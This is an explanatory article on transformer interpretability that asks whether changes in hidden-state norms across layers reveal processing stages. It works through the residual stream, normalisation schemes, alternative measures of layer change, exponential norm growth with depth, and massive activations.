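# Whether layer-wise activation norm changes mark computational stages in language models

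## What a layer does to a token, and what is claimed about norms

A large language model turns text into a list of vectors and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which changes the vectors a little. The length of a vector, called its norm, also changes along the way, and anyone with access to the model's internals can measure it at every layer with little compute. Some researchers use these changes to infer what the model is doing at each layer. They hold that it does little where the norm stays flat, starts a new stage of processing where a plot of the norm across layers bends, and reasons where the norm is high. How reliable these inferences are depends on what a layer does to a vector and how much of that affects the vector's norm.

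### From text to vectors and back

The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a starting vector for each one, called its embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the remaining steps. Every layer updates each token's vector. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into one score for every vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

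A token's hidden state is the vector that a model holds for it after a given layer. Models differ in how many layers they have and how many entries each hidden state contains. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) lists 48 layers and 1,600 entries for the older GPT-2 XL, and 32 layers and 4,096 entries for Llama-3-8B, which often appears in work on norms. The largest open models have more layers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, has 93 according to Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

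A layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer lets information pass between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over that token and all earlier ones, then mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, also called the feed-forward network, works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and projects the result back to the original size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve stored facts.

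Neither sublayer replaces the hidden state. Each computes a vector and adds it to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of transformers around this fact, and call the running sum the residual stream. After layer ℓ, a token's hidden state is

h_ℓ = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_ℓ

where h_0 is the embedding and each u is one layer's update, its attention output plus its MLP output. The stream does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it by adding the negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention sublayer) and some MLP neurons do exactly that. An update can therefore shorten a hidden state as well as lengthen it.

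### Length, and why sublayers ignore it

The norm here is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For example, a hidden state with three entries (real ones have thousands), (2, 3, 6), has norm √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7. If a layer adds the update (−1, 1, 2), the new state is (1, 4, 8), which has norm 9, so the signed norm change for that layer and token is +2.

Normalisation adds a complication. In pre-norm models, which *DepthBench* (2026) describes as the predominant design today, each sublayer works on a rescaled copy of the hidden state, while the residual stream itself stays unscaled. Early transformers rescaled after each sublayer instead.

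Two rescaling steps are common. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. For (2, 3, 6) that is about 4.04, which gives roughly (0.49, 0.74, 1.48). LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries and then divides by their standard deviation, which gives roughly (−0.98, −0.39, 1.37). Both results have length √3. Gupta and colleagues explain that either method rescales a vector with d entries to length √d, whatever its length was before. In Llama-3-8B, that length is 64. Learned factors then stretch or shrink the individual entries (LayerNorm usually adds a learned offset too), but these factors are the same for every token and cannot restore the vector's original length.

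If the hidden state had been (4, 6, 12), twice as long, RMSNorm would have returned the same three numbers. So in a pre-norm model, the length of a hidden state has almost no influence on what the next sublayer computes. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) point out in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that two states with the same direction and different lengths produce nearly the same update, but the update turns the shorter one much further. For example, an update of length 5 at right angles to the hidden state changes its direction by about 27 degrees if the state has length 10, but by only about 3 degrees if it has length 100. Because later sublayers work on direction, the update affects them much less in the second case, even though the layer did the same computation to produce it.

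Some recent models differ from this design. A few open models rescale both before and after each sublayer, a scheme known as sandwich norm. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) widens the single residual stream into several parallel ones and mixes them at every layer, so a token no longer has one obvious vector to measure. GLM-5.4, another entry in the *LLM Architecture Gallery*, runs its layers 27 to 54 twice per token, so "the norm after layer 30" has two values. The main studies that make claims about norms used more conventional models, with one stream and one pass through each layer.

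### Prompts, responses and two kinds of reasoning step

A language model processes tokens in two phases. In the first, it reads the prompt, whose tokens are all known in advance and can go through the layers in parallel, each drawing only on itself and the tokens before it. The model uses the final hidden state of the last prompt token to pick the first token of the response. In the second phase, it generates the rest of the response one token at a time, appending each new token to the text, sending it through all the layers, and using the result to pick the next. Both phases use the same layers, but the norm profiles may differ because the prompt contains text that someone else wrote and the response contains the model's own output. A study of norms therefore has to state which phase it measured.

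Hidden states form a grid of layers and tokens, so "change" can mean a difference across layers or across tokens. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) defines one quantity for the change between neighbouring layers at a single generation step, and another for the change between neighbouring generation steps at a single layer.

The phrase "reasoning step" has the same ambiguity. Working out who the mother of the author of *Frankenstein* was takes two inferences: the author was Mary Shelley, and Shelley's mother was Mary Wollstonecraft. A model that answers immediately, without writing anything first, has to make both inferences within the layers of a single pass. It might make the first in earlier layers than the second, and "step" then refers to a place in the depth of the stack. A model that writes out its reasoning can name Shelley in one sentence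 and Wollstonecraft in the next. These steps are places in the text, and every token of both sentences goes through every layer. A finding about one kind of step does not carry over to the other.

### Three claims about norms

The simplest claim is that a layer that barely changes a token's norm does little for that token. It comes from *Void in Language Models* (Shemiranifar, 2025), which sets a threshold on the signed norm change and treats the layers below it as unactivated, calling them "voids". In an ordinary run, however, every layer executes for every token and adds some update. "Unactivated" therefore has to mean that the update contributes little to the model's predictions, which experiments can check.

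*The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes a different claim, about high norms. It proposes that the norm of hidden states signals "reasoning intensity", with high values at the critical steps of an argument. The paper compares layers to find the depth at which reasoning concentrates, and compares tokens to find when it peaks in a response. These are two hypotheses, and each needs its own support. Norms might identify the important words in a written argument but not the layers that do the reasoning, because the norm is higher in late layers for every kind of text.

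The remaining claim is that bends in the norm curve are borders between processing stages. It doesn't come from a single paper, and it often appears as an interpretation of a plot. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, describe the late layers as entering "a distinct high-intensity thinking state". They base this on the activity of reasoning features, which are directions in the hidden state that a small network called a sparse autoencoder identifies, and then argue that the norm follows much the same curve. Other researchers have looked for borders in other curves. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) fits two breakpoints to a geometric measure unrelated to the norm and uses them to divide the layers into three phases.

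The three claims use different quantities. The idle-layer claim is about the signed norm change that one layer makes for one token. The reasoning claim is about the level of the norm. The border claim is about the shape of the whole curve of norm against depth, usually after averaging over many tokens, and an average can have a shape that few individual tokens share. The claims are easy to confuse because the average curve is often fairly flat in the middle and steep near the end, which makes one plot seem to show idle layers, a border and a burst of reasoning.

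The claims can also fail independently. A layer might greatly change a hidden state's direction without changing its norm. The idle-layer claim would then be wrong about that layer, regardless of what bends elsewhere in the curve mean. A bend might come from one layer that writes a very large vector for some housekeeping purpose, with the same kind of processing before and after it. And high norms might track reasoning from token to token even in a model whose layers all contribute and whose processing changes too gradually to have distinct stages.

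### What would count as a stage

A processing stage is a run of consecutive layers that share a function the layers just before and after them lack. Any curve can be divided into segments, so a visible bend in the norm curve is not enough to show that a new stage begins there.

First, the layers in the run must share a function, and researchers must establish that function without using the norm. If someone picks out layers 24 to 32 because the norm rises there and then calls them the reasoning stage, the rise is the only evidence for the label. A probe, a small classifier trained to extract some piece of information from hidden states, might provide independent evidence by showing at which layers that information becomes available. But Barez and colleagues place probes toward the correlational end of a spectrum of evidence, because a hidden state can contain information that the model doesn't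 use.

The border also has to be sharper than a smooth trend would produce. This is hard to show for norms. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) describes growth by orders of magnitude with depth as a general feature of transformers, and steady growth of that kind can look like a late surge. In a hypothetical 32-layer model where the norm starts at 10 and every layer increases it by exactly 10 per cent, the norm reaches about 46 after 16 layers, 98 after 24 and 211 after 32. The last quarter of the layers accounts for more than half of the total rise, and on a linear scale the curve seems to take off around layer 20, even though every layer increases the norm by the same percentage. On a logarithmic scale, the same curve is a straight line.

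Fitting breakpoints by computer does not remove the problem, because a procedure told to find two breakpoints will normally return two, even on a smooth curve. A more useful test compares a model of the curve that has a break with one that does not. The break should also stay at about the same layer when the prompts change and, ideally, show up in some other measure. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, the breakpoints stay in similar places across settings of the geometric measure, but the share of cases in which the target token ranks first changes continuously across all three phases.

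Finally, disturbing the layers of a stage should have a distinct effect. Researchers can skip a layer, weaken its output or run it again, and see what the model gets wrong. If layers 8 to 14 formed a stage that retrieves facts, skipping any of them should damage factual recall in particular, and skipping layer 20 should do some other kind of damage. A difference in the amount of damage is weaker evidence. All later layers depend on the early ones, so disturbing early layers tends to do more damage whatever their function. Removing a large update also disturbs the residual stream more than removing a small one, so a fair test compares disturbances of similar size at different depths.

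A lack of damage is also hard to interpret. If a model still answers correctly without a layer, it may not have needed that layer, or other components may have compensated for its removal. Barez and colleagues list this compensation, called the hydra effect, among the reasons why interventions may not cleanly reflect a mechanism.

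## Four ways to measure how much a layer changes a hidden state

Researchers use at least four measures of how much a layer changes a hidden state, and the same layer can score near zero on one and high on another. Let h be a token's hidden state before a layer, u the update that the layer adds, and |h| the norm of h.

- The signed norm change, |h + u| − |h|, is the difference in length before and after the layer.
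- The norm of the update, |u|, is the distance between the old hidden state and the new one.
- The relative update size, |u| / |h|, is that distance as a fraction of the old state's length.
- The change of direction is the angle between h and h + u. Many papers report its cosine instead, which is 1 when the direction stays the same, 0 when the state turns by 90 degrees and −1 when it reverses.

In the earlier example, the update (−1, 1, 2) lengthened the hidden state (2, 3, 6) from 7 to 9 and turned it by about 10 degrees. The update itself has norm √6, or about 2.4, which is 35 per cent of the hidden state's original norm.

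### The equation that connects them

The dot product h·u multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. Since the squared norm of a vector is its dot product with itself, expanding (h + u)·(h + u) gives

|h + u|² = |h|² + |u|² + 2h·u

In the example, 49 + 6 + 26 = 81, which is 9². The last term is positive if the update points partly along the hidden state, negative if it points partly against it, and zero if the two are at right angles. In the right-angle case, the new norm is √(|h|² + |u|²), which exceeds the old norm by only about |u|²/(2|h|) when the update is much shorter than the hidden state. A right-angle update a tenth as long as the hidden state lengthens the state by 0.5 per cent but turns it by almost 6 degrees. Halving the update roughly halves the turn and quarters the norm change.

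Real updates seem to be close to this case. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* reports that updates are roughly perpendicular to the residual stream at every depth in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Gupta and colleagues point out that two random vectors in a space with so many dimensions are nearly always almost perpendicular, which makes this result less surprising.

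When an update is only approximately orthogonal to the hidden state, a few degrees can determine whether the norm rises or falls. Suppose three layers each add an update 20 per cent as long as the hidden state, at slightly different angles to it. At 90 degrees, the norm rises by 2 per cent. At about 96 degrees, it doesn't change, because the negative dot-product term cancels |u|². At about 102 degrees, it falls by 2 per cent. In all three cases, the hidden state turns by between 11 and 12 degrees. Ranking the layers by signed norm change, the measure Shemiranifar thresholds, would order them from most to least active because of a few degrees' difference in the direction of their updates.

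Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, recorded both norms and angles for about two million tokens of web text. In Pythia-410m, a 24-layer model, the first and last layers change the norm a lot and turn the hidden state by nearly 90 degrees. The middle layers change the norm little but still turn the state. Liu and colleagues compared the tokens with an idealised one that turns by 0.45 radians, about 26 degrees, at each middle layer, and 99.6 per cent of tokens fell into the cluster that roughly matches it. The remaining 0.4 per cent mostly stop turning early, and the ones they checked were the first tokens of documents. Turning a vector by 26 degrees without changing its length takes an update about 45 per cent as long as the vector, so layers can make large updates even where the norm curve is flat.

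### Three updates to the same vector

An example with two-entry vectors shows how the measures can give different results. Before the update, the hidden state is h = (10, 0). The model uses RMSNorm, which rescales every two-entry vector to length √2, so the rescaled state is (1.41, 0).

| Update | New state | Signed norm change | Norm of update | Relative update size | Turn | What the next layer reads |
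|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | (15, 0) | +5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0° | (1.41, 0) |
| (−10, 10) | (0, 10) | 0 | 14.1 | 1.41 | 90° | (0, 1.41) |
| (0, 3) | (10, 3) | +0.44 | 3 | 0.3 | 17° | (1.35, 0.41) |

The signed norm change ranks the first update highest and the second lowest, while the change in the next layer's input gives the opposite order. Adding (5, 0) produces the largest norm increase in the table but leaves the next layer's input unchanged. Adding (−10, 10) completely replaces that input without changing the norm.

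The norm of the update and the relative update size measure how much a layer adds, whatever the direction, so they give the right result in the second case but overstate the change in the first. Relative update size does limit how far the hidden state can turn. For example, an update 0.3 times as long as the hidden state can turn it by at most about 17.5 degrees. A small relative update therefore guarantees a small change of direction, but a large one may change the direction a lot or not at all.

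The extra length in the first case still affects later layers, because the same update turns a longer state less. If the next layer adds (0, 3), the state (15, 0) turns by 11 degrees, compared with 17 for (10, 0).

*Prune&Comp* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that this matters in practice. It reports that every layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B increases the magnitude of the hidden state, in one early layer by more than 70 per cent. Deleting a layer therefore leaves later layers adding their updates to a smaller state, and those updates have too much influence. Chen and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the state by a constant. They removed five of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, averaged over three text collections. It was 28.7 with plain deletion and 14.6 with their full method, compared with 8.5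 for the intact model. The full method also chooses the layers one at a time and corrects the magnitude after each deletion, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the magnitude correction, but the correction also helped on its own.

### A norm jump with no effect at all

In a LayerNorm model, a layer can raise the hidden state's norm by any amount without changing the normalized input to any later layer, by adding the same constant to every entry. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries, which removes the constant.

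Adding the same number to every entry of a hidden state can change its norm without changing the output of LayerNorm. For example, adding 10 to each entry of (2, 3, 6) gives (12, 13, 16) and raises the norm from 7 to 23.9. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean, which is 3.67 for the first vector and 13.67 for the second, leaving (−1.67, −0.67, 2.33) both times. It then divides by the standard deviation, which is 1.70 for both, and returns (−0.98, −0.39, 1.37).

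The other measures have the same problem. Between (3, −3) and (13, 7), the update has norm 14.1, the relative update size is 3.3 and the angle is 73 degrees, even though the change has no effect. In a LayerNorm model, it is therefore safer to subtract the mean from each hidden state before measuring anything.

A constant added to every coordinate of a hidden state stays in the residual stream, but every later LayerNorm removes it from its own input, including the one just before the output. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to convert any pre-norm LayerNorm model into an equivalent RMSNorm model. The conversion subtracts the mean from the embeddings and adjusts each sublayer's output weights so that every update has mean zero. The converted model computes the same function, but its hidden states have smaller norms wherever the original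 ones had a nonzero mean.

The norm curve can also change while every prediction stays the same. Suppose an engineer changed layer 20 of a LayerNorm model to add a large constant to every entry of the hidden state, and layer 25 to subtract it again. The norm curve would gain a plateau with two sharp edges, which someone looking for processing stages might well pick out.

In trained models, hidden states contain little of the constant shift that LayerNorm deletes. Gupta and colleagues passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between the hidden states and a vector whose entries are all 1, which is the direction that LayerNorm deletes. In six models the average was within 1.3 degrees of a right angle, so there was almost nothing to delete. In GPT-2 XL it was 101 degrees, which means that about a fifth of the vector's length lies along the deleted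 direction, but removing that part would shorten the vector by only about 2 per cent. Constant shifts thus explain very little of the norms in these models. They still refute the general claim that a jump in norm implies computation, but researchers can check the means before making that inference about a particular LayerNorm model.

RMSNorm models do not have this exact problem, because RMSNorm does not subtract the mean. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced it as an alternative to LayerNorm that takes less compute, and showed that shifting the input changes the output. RMSNorm turns (3, −3) into (1, −1) but (13, 7) into about (1.25, 0.67), so the next layer would receive a different input.

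RMSNorm hides a change only if it alters the hidden state's length and not its direction, like adding (5, 0) to (10, 0). This is harder for a layer to produce than a constant shift. A constant shift is the same vector for every token, so a fixed offset in the layer's weights can produce it. To change only the length, the layer has to add a scaled copy of each token's own hidden state.

### When length does have a function

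Some norm increases affect the output, but not in a way one would naturally call reasoning. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons", which write mostly in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. The added length makes the final normalisation shrink the rest of the vector, which brings the scores of the candidate tokens closer together.

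For example, suppose the final hidden state is (3, 1, 0), and the output matrix uses the first entry as token A's score and the second as token B's, and does not use the third. After RMSNorm, A's score is 1.10 higher than B's, which gives A a probability of 75 per cent if these are the only two tokens. If a neuron adds (0, 0, 4) to the hidden state, the norm rises from 3.2 to 5.1. A is still the more likely token, but its lead shrinks to 0.68 and its probability falls to 66 per cent.

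In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), disabling the three strongest such neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy of the predictions (how widely the model spreads its probabilities) by more than 3 per cent, but changed the prediction loss by only 0.1 per cent. Disabling them in a version of the model fine-tuned to run without LayerNorm changed neither, so the neurons depend on normalisation to have any influence. The 2024 paper also found a similar group in the last layer of LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm. Part of a rise in the norm near the output might therefore be the model adjusting its confidence, and we can't distinguish that from anything more elaborate by looking at the norm alone.

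At the other extreme, *nGPT* (2024) introduced a transformer that rescales every hidden state to length 1. Each sublayer computes a new point, and the hidden state moves part of the way towards it. The paper reports that this model reached the same accuracy as a standard transformer in a quarter to a twentieth of the training steps. *Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) extends the design to hybrid models, which combine attention with Mamba-2 layers. Layers in these models change only the direction of the hidden state, so a plot of its norm against depth would be a horizontal line for every nGPT model, on every prompt.

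### Which measure for which question

The angle between successive hidden states, with the means subtracted first in a LayerNorm model, is the most direct of the four measures of whether a layer changed what later layers read. Liu and colleagues use it for this reason. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a similar measure, Block Influence, which uses the cosine between a layer's input and output to choose layers to delete. Liu and colleagues found that the average angle per middle layer in Pythia models is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so a cutoff that suits a 12-layer model would make the layers of a much deeper model appear to do very little.

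The norm of the update is a good measure of distance. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) adds up the distances between a word's hidden states at successive layers and uses the total to judge how indirect the path from the first layer to the last was. It measures sharp turns separately. Using the update norm to compare single layers is riskier because it ignores the length of the hidden state, and an update of a given size turns a longer hidden state less.

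Relative update size corrects for that. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) uses it to compare how much layers contribute at different depths, and *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) repeats the measurement in a study of family-relationship puzzles. Both papers also measure the cosine between the update and the hidden state, which differs from the cosine between successive states. For a single token, relative update size and this cosine together determine how far the hidden state turns and the percentage change in its norm. This does not hold for averages over many tokens.

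Csordás and colleagues interpret a cosine near zero between the update and the hidden state as writing new features, a negative cosine as erasing features, and a positive cosine as strengthening existing ones. They also point out a weakness in this interpretation. For example, if the hidden state is (10, 0) and the update is (−10, 10), the cosine is −0.71, which suggests erasure, but the update also adds a new component as large as the one it removes.

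The cosine also depends on whether the update is compared with the hidden state before or after the update is added. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) uses the state after. For an update of (0, 3) to a state of (10, 0), this gives a cosine of 0.29, while using the state before gives exactly zero. The paper marks a model's effective depth where the cosine changes from negative to positive, and this change may come at an earlier layer under one definition than under the other.

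The signed norm change shows whether the hidden state became longer or shorter. The state's length affects how easily later layers can change its direction and, after the last layer, how confident the predictions are. Shemiranifar instead uses the signed change to decide whether a layer is active. Zhang and colleagues use none of these measures because their claim is about the level of the norm.

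| Measure | What it measures | Studies that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed norm change | Gain or loss of length | Shemiranifar |
| Norm of the update | Distance moved | *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* |
| Relative update size | Size of the addition compared with the existing state | Csordás and colleagues; Curth and colleagues |
| Angle or cosine between successive states | Change in what later layers read | Liu and colleagues; Men and colleagues |

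Even the angle does not measure a layer's importance. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer can contain a layer that turns hidden states by an arbitrarily small amount but whose removal drops accuracy from perfect to zero. In the construction, later layers amplify this small change, while other layers make large changes to entries that never affect the answer.

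Similarly, layer 16 of the trained model OLMo barely changes the direction of hidden states, but removing it cuts accuracy by an average of 66 per cent across ten datasets. Over the middle layers, the correlation between the cosine measure and the accuracy lost by removing a layer was moderate in Pythia (0.46 in absolute value), weak in Mistral (0.23) and very weak in OLMo (0.15).

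## Why norms grow with depth even without stages

In most pre-norm models, the norm of the hidden state grows from layer to layer on almost any text. Heimersheim and Turner noticed this independently, in GPT-2 small and GPT2-XL respectively, and described it in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023). Turner measured the norm at every layer and token position in GPT2-XL on dozens of prompts, most of them written by GPT-4 to resemble the model's training text. Between layers 5 and 41, the norm grew roughly exponentially, by a factor of about 1.045 per layer.

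The two then compared other models in the GPT-2, OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. In most of them, the norm grew exponentially over long stretches of layers, but at different rates. In the smallest GPT-2 models it grew faster than exponentially, and in some GPT-Neo and Pythia models it fell in the last two layers. Gupta and colleagues later found the most extreme growth in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

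### A 48-layer model with no stages

Suppose that each of 48 layers increases the norm of the hidden state by 4.5 per cent, starting from 100. The norm reaches 288 halfway through and 827 at the end. The first layer adds 4.5 to the norm and the last adds 36. Someone who classified every layer with a signed norm change below 10 as inactive would include the first 19 layers.

But the layers in this model are all alike. If the updates are at right angles to the hidden state, each must be about 30 per cent as long as the state to produce this growth, and each turns the state by 17 degrees, at every layer from 1 to 48.

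To support a claim about stages, norms have to depart from this curve. High norms and large increases in late layers aren't evidence for a stage, because the curve has both. A change in the growth rate would be better evidence, for example if, on many different prompts, the ratio of each layer's norm to the previous layer's rose from 1.045 to 1.10 at layer 30 and stayed there. In GPT2-XL, the ratio is nearly constant from layer 5 to layer 41. If the model switches between kinds of processing in those layers, its average norm curve doesn't show it.

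### Where the growth comes from

Exponential growth in a pre-norm model needs explaining because LayerNorm rescales each layer's input. Layer 40 receives a vector about as long as the one layer 5 received, but it produces a larger output. Heimersheim and Turner considered two explanations. Later layers might have larger weights, or the hidden state might have some property that survives the rescaling and makes outputs larger, such as the number of features it contains.

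Tests on GPT2-XL favoured larger weights in later layers as the explanation for norm growth. One test multiplied together, for each of the 25 attention heads in a layer, the two matrices that determine what the head writes once its attention weights are fixed. The size of this product grew with depth at about the same rate as the real attention outputs. Another test fed random vectors of a fixed length into the MLPs. The outputs grew at the model's exponential rate from layer 30 to layer 43, although the inputs did not depend on the layer.

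The explanation is incomplete. Random inputs produced much larger MLP outputs than real hidden states did, and none of the individual MLP weight matrices grew at the expected rate. The share of MLP neurons that were active did grow between about layers 5 and 20.

Heimersheim and Turner also suggested that the growth might help later layers reduce the influence of earlier outputs. Suppose an early layer writes a vector v into the residual stream, and the model's predictions would be better if v were later removed. A later layer could cancel v by writing −v, but its input is a rescaled copy of the stream, which doesn't directly show how long v is. It is easier for each layer to write new vectors at a slightly larger size, so that v becomes a smaller part of the stream. With growth of 4.5 per cent per layer, a vector half as long as the hidden state after layer 5 is only a tenth as long as the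 hidden state after layer 41, even if no layer has removed any of it.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) argues that after L independent updates of length 1, the residual stream is about √L long, so the next layer needs an output of about that length to overwrite the stream's existing contents.

One reader of the post objected that the evidence showed how the norm grows but not why, and Heimersheim agreed that "we have only a guess" about the cause. Zach Furman argued that exponential growth is natural in any system that repeatedly applies similar steps, for roughly the same reason that gradients (the signals used to adjust weights in training) can explode or vanish in deep networks. Heimersheim answered that pre-norm models avoid the vanishing-gradient problem, and that he would not expect such a problem to produce such a clean curve. Furman replied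 that he meant a general property of repeated steps, not a fault in training. Another reader proposed that training mostly changes the last layers, but withdrew the simulation behind the idea when Heimersheim pointed out that its curve did not look exponential.

Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks weights, provides weaker evidence that growth is useful than it first seemed to. Large weights in later layers presumably improve the predictions if they persist despite weight decay. But Heimersheim and Turner later added that training often exempts LayerNorm's learned factors from weight decay, and their measurements had merged these factors into the weights. Weight decay may therefore not limit some of the growth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* also names these factors as the likely source of large outputs.

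### The Curse of Depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, treat the growth as a defect of pre-norm models. They track the variance of the hidden state's entries, which for a state with mean zero is the squared norm divided by the number of entries. A fourfold rise in variance is therefore a twofold rise in the norm. They assume that hidden states and weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and derive that the variance at layer ℓ is proportional to

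σ₁² × (1 + 1/σ₁) × (1 + 1/σ₂) × … × (1 + 1/σ_{ℓ−1})

where σ_k is the standard deviation of the entries at layer k. The paper's abstract describes the growth as exponential, but the result itself only places it between linear and exponential. If the proportionality is read as an equality, σ rises by roughly a half at each layer, so the norm follows something close to a straight line. The exponential curves that researchers measure in trained models need some further cause, such as the larger weights in GPT2-XL.

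The "curse" is that deep layers come to behave as if they passed their input through unchanged. A small change in a layer's input reaches its output both directly, along the residual stream, and through the sublayers, where normalisation divides it by σ. As σ grows, the sublayers' contribution shrinks, so the change reaches the output mostly along the residual stream.

Sun, Song and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input at layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ. In a pre-norm model with 130 million parameters, the variance at the final layer reached 175 during training without the scaling but stayed at about 25 with it, which makes the norm about 2.6 times smaller. This much flatter norm curve went with slightly better predictions, as perplexity fell from 26.7 to 25.8. The scaling also helped in larger models.

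It is less certain why LayerNorm Scaling helps. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) applied three diagnostics of how much a model uses its later layers and found no discernible benefit from the method. If anything, it concentrated computation in earlier layers. Curbing norm growth may therefore improve a model without making its deep layers contribute more. Depth also affects the final norm. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports higher last-layer variance in deeper pre-norm models of the same width, so comparing raw norms between models is misleading.

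### Moving the normalisation

The position of the normalisation step can change how activation norms vary with depth. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tracked the variance of hidden states in models with 1.5 billion parameters, from before training until they had processed 6.3 billion tokens. In post-norm models, which rescale the stream itself after every addition, the variance stayed roughly constant. In pre-norm models, it grew linearly with depth before training, as *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) also derives in theory, and the growth became exponential during training.

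Kim and colleagues also tested the sandwich scheme, which they call Peri-LN. It normalises each sublayer's output as well as its input, so every update has about the same variance and the total variance grows roughly linearly with depth. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), OLMo2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use this scheme. It does not guarantee slow growth, because learned factors after the output normalisation can enlarge the updates. Figliolia and Millidge argue that these factors are often exempt from weight decay and can make the norm rise quickly. In their experiments, standard models reached norms up to 120 times those of a design that controls the size of each layer's contribution.

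Even post-norm models have a form of norm growth, which normalization hides. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) analyses a training failure in which the hidden states of all tokens become identical. It proves that in this state, any nonzero gradient step on a sublayer's output weights lengthens the vector that enters RMSNorm. The vector's length doesn't affect RMSNorm's output, so the gradient is perpendicular to the vector, and a perpendicular step always makes a vector longer. RMSNorm then restores the standard length, so a plot of norms after each layer would not show the growth.

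The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another way to hold the norm steady. After n sublayers, the model divides the sum of their outputs by √n, which keeps the norm constant if the outputs have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other. The division doesn't change the hidden state's direction, and each sublayer normalises its input. A model with the same weights and an ordinary residual stream would therefore make the same predictions, apart from the effects of rounding and the tiny constant that normalisation adds to avoid dividing by zero, even though its norm would rise with depth.

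A reader of Heimersheim and Turner's post had suggested something similar in 2023, multiplying the stream by 0.957 (1/1.045) before each addition. Heimersheim replied that he thought the stream's growth was itself useful because it makes old content fade, and that he did not see the larger weights as compensation for it. But under the reader's scheme, old content would fade just as fast without the norm growing.

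The table compares four 48-layer models that start from a norm of 100. Within each model, every layer follows the same rule.

| What each layer does | Final norm | First signed change | Last signed change | Where something similar occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthens the state by 4.5 per cent | 827 | +4.5 | +36 | GPT2-XL, layers 5 to 41 |
| Adds 15 to its length | 820 | +15 | +15 | Early training, when updates mostly point along the state (Figliolia and Millidge) |
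| Adds an update of length 100 at right angles | 700 | +41 | +7 | Pre-norm models before training; Peri-LN models (Kim and colleagues) |
| Rescales the state to length 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | Post-norm models (Kim and colleagues) |

Judged by signed norm change, the late layers are the most active in the first model, all layers are equally active in the second, the early layers are the most active in the third, and no layers are active in the fourth. The right baseline therefore depends on the architecture. A late rise would be unremarkable in GPT2-XL but would need an explanation in a Peri-LN model.

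### Massive activations

These curves describe ordinary tokens. A few tokens, usually including the first, follow a very different curve because they have massive activations, which are single, extremely large entries. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count an entry as massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median for the hidden states. In LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four such entries among roughly 40,000 for a short text. The largest was 2,622, and the median was 0.2.

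The tokens with massive activations differ between models. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has them. LLaMA2-7B also has them at the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-70B and Mistral-7B also have them at various punctuation marks and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

Massive activations appear abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers, they arise at layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced them in Qwen3-4B to layer 7, where the MLP produces most of the activation and the RMSNorm before it helps set the size. They found one such layer in models from several families. After that layer, the first token's norm stays flat through the middle layers, and its hidden state points in nearly the same direction whatever the prompt.

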